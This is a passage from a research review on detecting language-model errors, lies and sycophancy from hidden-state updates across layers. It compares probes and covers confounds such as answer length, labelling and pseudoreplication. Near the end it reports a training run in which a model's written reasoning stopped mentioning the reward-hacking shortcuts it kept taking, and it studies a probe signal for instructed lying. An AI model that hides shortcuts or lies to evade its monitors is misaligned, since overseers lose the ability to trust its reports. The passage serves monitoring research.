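| Llama 3 8B | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

The ICR Probe wins 10 of the 12 comparisons, losing only on TriviaQA in two of the three models. Much of its advantage seems to come from the attention pattern. In a test on Gemma 2 that replaced the attention weights with equal ones, the score measured only how unevenly the update aligned with the context. AUROC fell to between 0.772 and 0.799 on the four benchmarks, and the probe beat SAPLMA only on SQuAD.

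Static probes can also do much better than SAPLMA did here. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering set. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that logistic regression on the state at one well-chosen layer averaged 0.952 over three models and three benchmarks, matching or beating 12 more complex designs. Lee and colleagues used supplied answers, so a probe may be able to detect the wrong ones from their wording, while Zhang and colleagues describe their answers as generated. The figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much a static probe's score depends on the test.

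### Speed, acceleration and curvature

A detector would be even simpler if the model's internal state followed, for example, a longer or more crooked path through the layers when the answer was wrong. Damirchi and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They ran each benchmark question through each model once with each candidate answer and recorded the updates at every token and layer.

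They then calculated speed (the length of an update), acceleration (the change in speed from one layer to the next), jerk (the change in acceleration), total path length and two kinds of curvature. Directional curvature is the cosine of the angle between successive updates. Higher values therefore mean a straighter path, although the paper says they indicate more abrupt turns.

The other kind, kinematic curvature, divides the length of the change between successive updates by the square of the current update's length. It reflects changes in step length as well as bending, so it can be above zero on a straight path. For example, if the steps along such a path grow from length 1 to length 2, the kinematic curvature is (2 − 1)/2² = 1/4.

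Damirchi and colleagues used the known correct answers to look for rules that separate right answers from wrong ones, which gave these measures the best possible chance. Speed did best, and on some benchmarks choosing an answer by speed was more accurate than choosing the one Llama gave the highest probability. But no measure beat Llama's probabilities consistently, and the results for Qwen were even less consistent. Using only the answer's tokens, using only the last token, or averaging over tokens made the results worse. Furuya and Tanimura, who proposed StALT, likewise found that average update length was a poor predictor of correctness.

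### Reading the updates themselves

Damirchi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the full updates, because lengths and angles don't show what an update changes. They call this method Truth as a Trajectory. The classifier is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence of vectors one at a time and keeps a running summary. After the last update, it estimates the probability that the candidate answer is right. It has 4.76 million parameters, about 300 times as many as the ICR Probe.

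The researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on eight others to see whether it had learned something more general than that benchmark's style of question. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the unseen benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. The static probe reads the answer's last token at the middle layer.

| Trained on | Static probe | Update reader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 |
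| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| BoolQ | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| CosmosQA | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| SocialIQA | 59.2 | 64.9 |

The update reader is ahead in every row, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. After training on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, it scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. That score looks suspicious, because a reader trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1 percent. Some feature of the BoolQ candidates other than their correctness may have raised it. Without BoolQ, the update reader's lead in the ARC-Challenge row shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

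The update reader also has far more input than the static probe in this comparison, because it receives updates from every token and layer. To test which input mattered, Damirchi and colleagues restricted it to the last token's updates at all layers. Its accuracy on unseen benchmarks was 73.7 percent after training on ARC-Challenge and 76.1 percent after training on ARC-Easy. With updates from all tokens but only one layer, accuracy fell to 70.4 and 70.8 percent, about the same as the static probe. Using updates from all layers therefore seems to help, and for the reader trained on ARC-Easy, the last token's updates were almost enough to match the full input.

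The order of the updates may matter too. A network that processed each update separately and averaged the results scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower on unseen benchmarks. But it also had no information about which layer each update came from, so labelling the updates by layer might recover some of the loss, even without the order.

In their original abstract, Damirchi and colleagues say that their method uncovers "geometric invariants" that distinguish valid reasoning. The published abstract refers to "structural patterns" instead. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because an invariant property should transfer well from every benchmark, and the reader trained on BoolQ transferred poorly.

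### What subtraction discards

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* measures how much accuracy a detector loses when it reads updates without the states they start from. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, a static probe on Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct answer for 68.6 percent of questions, compared with 62.2 percent for an LSTM trained on updates.

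Damirchi and colleagues had found the opposite order for the same model and benchmark, where the static probe scored 75.3 percent and the update reader 82.2 percent. Differences in data preparation, training or scoring could explain the conflict. The update reader's advantage isn't robust to such choices. In the later paper, when both were trained on one dataset and tested on unseen benchmarks, the update reader did better than the probe for five of the six training datasets, but slightly worse for ARC-Challenge (63.2 against 64.1 percent).

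The static probe is more accurate, but its input contains more information about the answer's wording, and a probe that relies on wording may fail when the questions change. When the researchers tried to predict a numerical summary of each answer's text, the state at one layer explained 8.6 percent of the variation, compared with 0.7 percent for the update reader. In a second test, answers with similar states had wording 2.26 times as similar as random pairs of answers. For the update reader, the ratio was 1.01, so similarity there revealed almost nothing about wording.

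The paper attributes this difference to subtraction, but the comparison is uneven. For the static probe, the researchers tested the full 4,096-entry state, but for the update reader they tested only the 256-entry summary that the LSTM had learned to produce. The LSTM itself might have discarded the wording, so the raw updates could still contain it.

The paper's own detector has three parts. The LSTM reads updates, while a region reader and a direction reader restore limited information about the state. Both readers use states from six layers, scaled to length 1. The region reader assigns the last token's states to one of 128 learned categories and outputs only the category, so its output is the same for any two answers in the same category. The direction reader reduces each layer's state to eight numbers for every answer token, which retains finer differences. A small network combines the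 three parts into one score.

On unseen benchmarks, this detector was 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the update reader, depending on the training set. The "12%" in the paper's abstract is the largest of these gains, in percentage points. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 75.2 percent, a relative improvement of 19 percent.

Classifier size doesn't explain the gain. On four of the reasoning benchmarks, an update reader enlarged to 25.7 million parameters scored about ten points lower on average than the three-part detector, which has 5.1 million. The depth of the states mattered more. Average accuracy on all eight reasoning benchmarks was 63.7 percent when the two added parts read states from the first third of the network, 75.6 percent when they read from the middle third, and 69.5 percent when they read from the last third.

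The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the eight reasoning benchmarks for three models. The update reader matched the static probe in one Qwen model and was less accurate in the other.

| Model | Static probe | Update reader | Three-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

An internal detector may be unnecessary for some errors. In the FACTOR benchmarks, each wrong option changes a single fact in an otherwise correct passage. Choosing the option to which Llama assigned the highest probability was right 58 to 75 percent of the time. The three-part detector, which had been trained only on reasoning questions, was right 52 to 70 percent of the time.

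### Finding the layer where an answer goes wrong

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, try both to detect an error and to find the layer responsible for it. They had five models answer HaluEval prompts in their own words and used ChatGPT to label each answer as hallucinated or not.

The method tracks how the top next token compares with its closest competitors across layers. At each layer, it decodes the state and picks out the top token and its 32 closest competitors. Subtracting a competitor's output vector from the top token's gives a direction, and moving the state in that direction raises the top token's score relative to the competitor's. For each window of eight layers, the method finds the 16 directions that best summarise these differences and describes the state by its position along them.

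The 16 directions change from one window to the next, so the method rotates one set of coordinates to match the other as closely as possible before comparing positions in different windows. It then records how far the state moves at each layer, how sharply it turns, how much the feed-forward network and attention contribute, and how much the directions have changed.

A recurrent network takes these measurements as input and scores every combination of token and layer. The method treats the highest-scoring combination as the source of the error. To repair the answer, it goes back to that token and generates the rest again while limiting the movement at that layer. It caps movement along the 16 directions at 1.05 times the typical movement in the earlier text and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. For example, if the typical step along these directions has length 2, the method shortens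 a step of length 3 to 2.1.

The layer that most influences the detector is often the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In question answering with Qwen2.5, the most influential measurements came from the second layer for every wrong answer the detector caught and for 99.6 percent of the right answers it flagged by mistake. In Gemma 2, they came from the first layer, with almost identical percentages. A layer that stands out equally for right and wrong answers is unlikely to be where a particular error began.

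The repairs give somewhat better evidence. The table shows the share of question-answering responses that ChatGPT labelled as hallucinated, averaged over the five models.

| Treatment | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Generate again, with no limit on movement | 11.7% |
| Limit movement at a random layer | 11.3% |
| Limit movement at the chosen layer | 9.8% |

More than half of the improvement came from simply generating the text again. Choosing the layer with the detector instead of at random lowered the rate by another 1.5 points and gave the lowest rate in all five models. The chosen layer is therefore a better place to intervene than a random one, but this doesn't establish that the layer caused the error.

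Jeong and colleagues attempted repairs only on answers that ChatGPT had already labelled as hallucinated, so the repairs could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. That could happen in real use, because the detector also flags answers that are not hallucinated. In question answering, only 39 percent of the Qwen2.5 answers it flagged were hallucinated, so most repairs would have been unnecessary.

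### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

On the models' own answers, Jeong and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.76 in question answering and 0.52 to 0.58 in dialogue. Static probes can reach 0.95 or more on supplied answers, but the labels and tasks differ, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the detectors.

A model's own wrong answers are probably harder to detect than wrong answers supplied to it. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the prompt supplies "Sydney" as the answer, the model's internal states may show that the word was unexpected. When the model generates "Sydney" itself, it has probably assigned that answer a high probability, so that sign may be missing.

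Choosing among candidates is also easier than judging one answer alone. Suppose a detector scores the right and wrong answers to one question 0.9 and 0.7, and the right and wrong answers to another 0.4 and 0.2. Picking the higher-scoring answer is correct both times, but no single threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the AUROC is only 0.75. A monitor that receives one answer per question can't make this comparison.

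Truth as a Trajectory and the three-part detector have so far been tested only on supplied candidate answers. Truth as a Trajectory leaves to future work the reasoning that a model generates itself, and the paper on the three-part detector states that the detector has never judged an answer on its own.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compare 22 detection methods on both kinds of benchmark. On HaluBench, which they class as freely generated, their two best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, where a model had to base its answers on retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. These tests may not show whether a model's states reveal its own errors. The researchers tested 12 models on the same fixed set of labelled responses, so most of the models must have been processing text they hadn't written.

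### Whether updates add information to the states

The updates contain less information than the full set of states. Every update is the difference between two states, so it can be calculated from them, but the states can't be recovered from the updates alone because the same updates could have started from any state.

For a linear probe, subtraction isn't even a useful shortcut. If w is the list of weights that the probe gives to the entries of an update, then

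w · (h(l+1) − h(l)) = w · h(l+1) − w · h(l)

An update is the difference between the states at two adjacent layers, so a linear probe that reads both states can learn to use the update without being given it separately. A probe that reads only one layer's state can gain information from the update, but it can also gain information from the next layer's state. If subtraction helps a detector that already reads many layers, it must do so by removing misleading content or by making a useful pattern easier to learn from limited data.

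Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results fit this argument. Their DRIFT probe uses the differences between states at four upper layers, along with the cosine and distance between each pair. On HaluBench, its AUROC was within 0.004 of that of SAPLMA, which uses a single state. They also tested a version that used upper-layer states without subtracting them, and concluded that the probe's performance came mainly from the choice of layers.

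Damirchi and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same LSTM on states instead of updates. The table shows the LSTM's average accuracy (in percent) on unseen benchmarks.

| Trained on | States | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.9 | 76.8 |

States did better in two of the three cases, so much of the improvement over a static probe must come from reading many layers and tokens with a more powerful classifier. The exception is OpenBookQA, whose prompts usually include a relevant fact before the question. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that a classifier that reads states may learn to rely on this extra text, which the other benchmarks lack.

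Their experiments on toxic language show a weaker version of the same pattern. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, the LSTM did better with states for all four models. On ToxiGen, a benchmark with more implicit hate speech, it did better with updates for three of the four, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. We would expect this if subtraction removes some content specific to the training data, but the effect is small.

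Updates are useful mainly because they filter out distractions, but they sometimes filter out useful information too. A variant of the three-part detector that scores each part separately shows both effects. On ARC-Challenge, the direction reader, which doesn't use updates, was right 73.2 percent of the time, and adding the other two parts raised this only to 75.1 percent. On VitaminC, a test of whether evidence supports a claim, the update reader was the best single part, at 60.3 percent, compared with 53.1 for the direction reader and 55.9 for the region reader. All three together reached 65.0 percent, so updates can still help a detector that has only a compressed version of the states.

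## What the wrong-answer detectors respond to

These detectors may be responding to something that tends to accompany error, such as an answer's length or subject, rather than to error itself. Such a detector works only while that property and error occur together, so researchers have tried to vary these properties separately or keep them constant.

### Answers that are bad in only one way

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote flawed answers, each with a single fault. Their questions asked for the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appears in a sequence. Correct responses followed a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They made responses incorrect by adding a whole number to the answer, underconfident by inserting a word such as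 "probably", and irrelevant by attaching them to a different question. They made others incoherent by repeating them with conflicting answers, and cut some short.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read each question with its response, and the researchers calculated three statistics at every layer. The hidden score measures how widely the tokens' states spread out. If H is a table with one row for the state of each of the m tokens, then

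hidden score = log det(H × Hᵀ) / m

The determinant is the squared volume that the states span, so it is larger when the state vectors are long and point in different directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over those directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. A high value on any of the three is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

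The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault. Each figure comes from the best of 32 layers, which biases it somewhat upward.

| Fault | Subjects | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Maths | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Incorrect | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Incorrect | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Incorrect | All three | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
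| Underconfident | All three | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | All three | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | All three | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | All three | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

When the subjects are pooled, the hidden score and attention score detect irrelevant answers far better than incorrect ones. Their AUROCs for incoherent answers are near zero because those answers nearly always scored lower than correct ones, so a detector that flags high scores would miss them.

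Matrix entropy may partly measure length. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so longer responses can score higher. The incoherent responses were long because they repeated themselves, and matrix entropy detected them perfectly. The incomplete responses were short, and matrix entropy tended to rank them below correct answers.

### Why pooling subjects hides the errors

The hidden score does well in maths and badly on the pooled questions because each subject has its own typical score. For example, right and wrong answers might score 10 and 12 in maths, 20 and 22 in history, and 30 and 32 in counting. The wrong answer scores higher in every subject, but a wrong maths answer scores lower than a right answer in history or counting. Across all nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one scores higher in only six, so the AUROC falls from 1 within each subject to 0.67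 on the pooled questions.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a similar problem with individual questions. Certain feed-forward activations consistently differed between a question's true and false answers, but the baseline varied from question to question, so the values for true and false answers overlapped across the pooled questions.

Yeats and colleagues removed the baseline by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They made six copies of each response by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to its answer, then calculated

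adjusted score = (score − average score of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' scores

In the example, a right maths answer scores 10 and its copies, which are all wrong, score 12, so the right answer is 2 below their average. A wrong maths answer and its copies also score 12, except for one copy that may happen to be right. Wrong answers in any subject therefore stay close to the average of their copies, or slightly above it. On the smallest errors, with all subjects pooled, this adjustment raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89.

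The repair is harder to use outside this experiment. The model has to process seven versions of each response instead of one. Someone, or another model, must also find the answer in the response and replace it with plausible alternatives. This is easy for a number but hard for a legal argument or a paragraph that makes several claims.

The method also depends on the model's own knowledge. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, that date may stand out from its altered copies just as the right one would. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the seven versions would be simpler, so the internal statistics are worth using only if they work better than that comparison.

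These statistics describe states and attention, so the results apply to update-based signals only by analogy. Subtracting one layer's state from the next would remove a subject's baseline if that baseline were the same at both layers, but the updates could have their own baselines. Testing this directly would mean calculating update sizes, cosines and detector scores on the same altered answers, first within each subject and then with the subjects pooled.

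There is some evidence that probes trained on layer differences transfer poorly to other benchmarks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe, which uses differences between upper layers, on HaluBench. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 on that benchmark but only 0.48 to 0.60 on five others. The benchmarks differ in format as well as subject, so these results don't isolate the effect of subject.

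### Answer length and the choice of labels

A detector can also get a good score by recognising long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared established detectors with answer length on three question-answering datasets. For each question, the researchers generated one main answer, which GPT-4o mini labelled as correct or incorrect, and sampled ten more. The table shows the average AUROC when the prompt included five worked examples.

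| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (variation in internal states) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

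Average length was better than Eigenscore at detecting wrong answers in Mistral, and variation in length was narrowly better in Llama. No length measure beat semantic entropy in either model. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral. Length and Eigenscore are each only moderately related to correctness, so their shared link with correctness can't explain correlations this high. Eigenscore must depend on length itself, or on something closely tied to it.

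Refusals may partly explain why answer length works well for detecting hallucinations. The researchers counted a refusal as a hallucination, and Llama refused 19 percent of the questions in one dataset and 22 percent in another. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a typical correct answer such as "Paris", so a length measure can flag it without detecting any false claim.

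The way researchers label answers can make length look even more informative. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and label an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is the single word "1813", a correct answer of n words that includes it scores 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer of six or more words is labelled wrong. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it is labelled correct.

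Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral tended to give wordier answers. ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8 percent of its answers on one dataset as correct, while GPT-4o mini labelled 39.0 percent as correct. Averaged over the three datasets, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.644 with GPT-4o mini's. Much of Eigenscore's apparent success also depended on the labels, since its AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.656 with the same change.

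The largest fall the researchers report for an established detector is 45.9 percent, for perplexity on one dataset, where its score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They calculated that percentage by dividing the difference by the lower score. The fall is 31 percent of the original score.

Length doesn't explain every detector's success. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, while a static probe reached 0.894. Comparing only responses from the same tenth of the length range lowered the probe's AUROC only slightly, to 0.881.

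### False answers that fit the question

Some false answers use almost the same words as the true one. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, predicts that angles cannot separate such errors from correct answers.

The prediction is about sentence encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector, and not about the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Training these encoders pulls the vectors of related texts together whether or not the texts are true. Marín calculated the direction from each question's vector to its answer's vector and compared it with the average direction for truthful answers. On 817 pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.535, which is indistinguishable from chance.

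Other results from the same test are harder to reconcile with the prediction. The cosine between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, so false answers tended to be closer to the question. Reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 0.635, while a classifier trained on the full vectors reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more cautious than its false ones. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require answers matched for length and caution. Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis and offers no proof.

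A language model's internal states can contain more information about truth than these vectors do. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The test used the state at the final full stop, so the token at the measured position was the same in both statements. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, one direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and a static probe reached 0.989.

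Vicidomini put both statements in each pair in either the training data or the test data, and repeated the analysis with true and false randomly swapped within pairs. With these meaningless labels, choosing the best layer gave an average AUROC of 0.588, so the real result is well above what layer selection alone can produce. Errors within a familiar frame can therefore be told apart from true statements using at least one model's internal states, when the statements are simple and the model probably knows the facts.

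### Counting tokens as independent cases

A study can also find a difference where none exists by counting many measurements from the same prompt as separate evidence. Suppose two prompts lead to true answers with average scores of 4 and 6, and two others lead to false answers with scores of 5 and 9. The group averages are 5 and 7, but with only two prompts in each group, a difference of 2 could easily arise by chance. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of chance variation) is about 2.2.

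Now suppose each answer has 60 tokens, and every token has the same score as its answer. If we count each token as a separate case, each group has 120 cases, the standard error falls to 0.2, and the difference looks overwhelming. But we have learned nothing new, because the tokens only repeat the scores of the same four answers. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) measures how much this matters in practice. Korun had GPT-2 small write 60-token continuations of 45 prompts: 15 with almost no context, such as "It is", 15 that were ambiguous, and 15 that combined technical terms the model had probably never seen together. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random samples, measuring the length of the final layer's state and its cosine with the centres of clusters of typical states.

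Korun found a significant difference between the ambiguous and technical prompts on one of the cosine measures in 80 percent of the runs when counting tokens, but in only 5 percent when counting prompts. Across the cosine comparisons, counting tokens produced significant results 4 to 16 times as often as counting prompts. Counting prompts, which is the correct method, left almost no differences in angle.

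The results for state length are less clear. The technical prompts had the shortest average states in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from the low-context prompts was significant in only four. Korun treats the consistent direction as a sign of a real effect that 15 prompts are too few to confirm. But all 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so the consistency shows only that the result doesn't depend on random sampling. Different technical prompts might give a different result. Korun suggests using at least 30 prompts per group, but a standard calculation gives about 60 to detect an effect of this size 80 percent of the time. Korun also did not check whether the continuations were false, so the experiment compares kinds of prompt rather than right and wrong answers.

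We can estimate how much information repeated measurements add from how similar they are. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of measurements per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same prompt. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With 60 tokens per prompt and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 6.9, so 900 tokens are equivalent to about 130 independent cases. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of whether Gemini models flatter their users, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent cases. The main findings still held after the researchers corrected for this.

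### What a convincing test would control for

A study that claims to detect error from updates would need to

- match right and wrong answers for length and wording;
- test the detector on new subjects, and repeat the test on other models;
- keep all the answers to a prompt in either the training or the test data, and count prompts instead of tokens when estimating uncertainty;
- compare the detector with the model's output confidence and with a static probe on the same answers.

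Matching wording matters because a benchmark's text alone can reveal which answers are wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a text-similarity score that uses nothing from inside the model had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. DRIFT reached 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model generated its own answers. Negation causes a related problem. In Vicidomini's experiments, a direction learned from positive statements separated true from false in other positive statements with an AUROC of 0.981, but its AUROC was 0.079 on negated ones because it usually ranked them in reverse. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that probes in early layers may detect whether a sentence is negated instead of whether it is true.

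Two models' states generally have no entries in common, so researchers usually have to retrain a detector for each new model. Alternatively, one model can read text that other models wrote, as in *Grounding Probes*. Leaving one of those models' text out of the training data lowered the probe's AUROC by about 0.02. These probes also show that the near-chance results on RAGTruth reported by Hussain and Kantarcioglu are not a general limit. Two of their scores, 0.39 and 0.78, fall outside the range they report, and they used only 500 responses, which may have been too few to train good probes.

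Counting prompts requires similar care. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts paraphrases of a question as one prompt, which reduces 195 prompts in one test to 75.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made the strictest comparison with output confidence, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first trained a classifier on everything available without looking inside the model, including the prompt, the answer's text and length, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added the score from a static probe. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

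| Task | Without internal states | Static probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Used alone, the probe did much better on the recall task than on multiple choice, but it added only 0.004 on recall, compared with 0.039 on multiple choice. Both gains remained when the researchers counted prompts. The recall result may not extend to new identifiers, because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. The equivalent test for an update-based detector would start with a classifier that already includes the static probe.

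The table lists the results of these controls for five detectors that use changes in state.

| Detector | Passed | Failed or passed only in part |
|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe, by Zhang and colleagues | Beat a static probe in 10 of 12 comparisons | Lost to that probe on TriviaQA in two of three models |
| Truth as a Trajectory, by Damirchi and colleagues | Beat a one-layer static probe on unseen benchmarks | Did worse with updates than with states after two of three training sets |
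| Three-part detector, from *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | Beat a static probe in three models | Less accurate than output probabilities when wrong answers differed by a single fact |
| DRIFT, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Beat average token probability on HaluBench, 0.91 to 0.56 | No better than states from the same layers, and transferred poorly |
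| StALT, by Furuya and Tanimura | Predicted correctness among Qwen3 4B responses of similar length | Did worse than length alone in all four models outside the Qwen3 family |

*TriLens* (2026) tests the ICR Probe more fairly, comparing it with perplexity, entropy and static probes on the same data and keeping related examples together. A high score could still reflect answer length rather than error, unless the answers were also matched for length.

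## Whether layer updates can reveal lying, sycophancy and jailbreaks

A model lies when it gives a false answer despite having the information to give the true one. If lying produces a distinctive pattern of changes from layer to layer, a monitor could distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which a wrong-answer detector can't do. Developers also want to catch sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

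Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but training can make that reasoning less candid. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

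A monitor that reads internal states doesn't depend on what the model writes. But Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can catch the most serious failures.

### A direction that turns when a model lies

Yang and colleagues asked three models trained to follow instructions (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B) whether factual statements were true or false. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, to tell the model to answer truthfully in the honest condition and falsely in the lying condition. They wrote 156 versions of the lying prompt to check that the results did not depend on one wording.

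For each condition and layer, they calculated

d(l) = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

They then took the cosine between the honest and lying versions of d(l). In Llama, true and false statements first separated into two clusters, and the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction turned away from the honest one, passing through a right angle and ending up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. OLMo often failed to lie when told to, and its results were noisier.

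This is a measure of change across depth, because the direction can change between layers only through the updates:

d(l+1) − d(l) = average update for true statements − average update for false statements

If c(l) is the cosine between the two directions at layer l, the amount of turning is

rotation = the largest value of c(i) − c(j), for any layer i in the first half and j in the second

Rotation ranges from 0 to 2. Chance alone can make it large, because a 32-layer model has 256 such pairs of layers and the formula uses the most extreme one. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rotation each time. The p-value in the table is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much rotation as the real labels.

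| Task | Prompts | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Taking another person's perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

In the perspective task, which involves no deception, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on for Bob. The direction separates left from right instead of true from false, and it rotates almost as much as it does when the model lies. Rotation therefore isn't specific to deception, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it reflects a general way of transforming information.

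The other two rows fit the paper's account less well. The main text describes rotation in sycophancy as robust, but 63 percent of the shuffles produced at least as much rotation. Hallucination was meant to be a control without rotation, but it showed a smaller, statistically significant rotation. This task compares questions the model usually gets right with questions it gets wrong at least 8 times out of 10, with no instruction to deceive. Yang and colleagues warn that the cosine is less informative in this task, because the states for true and false statements separate less cleanly and form curved patterns.

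### Turning the fact or preparing the answer

The direction could also turn without the model changing how it represents the fact. Suppose a state has two entries, one for whether the statement is true and one for the answer the model is preparing. At an early layer, true statements have the state (1, 0) and false ones have (−1, 0) in both conditions, so the directions for the two conditions have a cosine of 1.

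Later layers write the answer into the second entry. In the honest condition, the states become (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, −3) for false ones. In the lying condition, they become (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The two directions are now (2, 6) and (2, −6). Their cosine is −0.8, so the rotation is 1.8, although the first entry, which records whether the statement is true, hasn't changed.

On this account, the turn shows only that the model is about to give the opposite answer. Any task that reverses the answer, including the perspective task, should produce the same turn. Hallucination should produce it too, because a model that is wrong about a true statement answers "false". This explanation works only if the model is already preparing its answer at the token where the researchers measure the state.

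One could test this by having the model write "A" for true and "B" for false in half the prompts, and the reverse in the other half. Averaging over both halves would cancel the answer letter's contribution. If the direction still turned, the cause would have to be something more abstract than the token the model is about to write.

The patching experiment doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. Copying the outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the rotation, and Yang and colleagues attribute both changes to a common cause. Copying the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15, so they can't have started the rotation, which begins at about layer 9, but they may account for most of it.

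### Single answers and role-play

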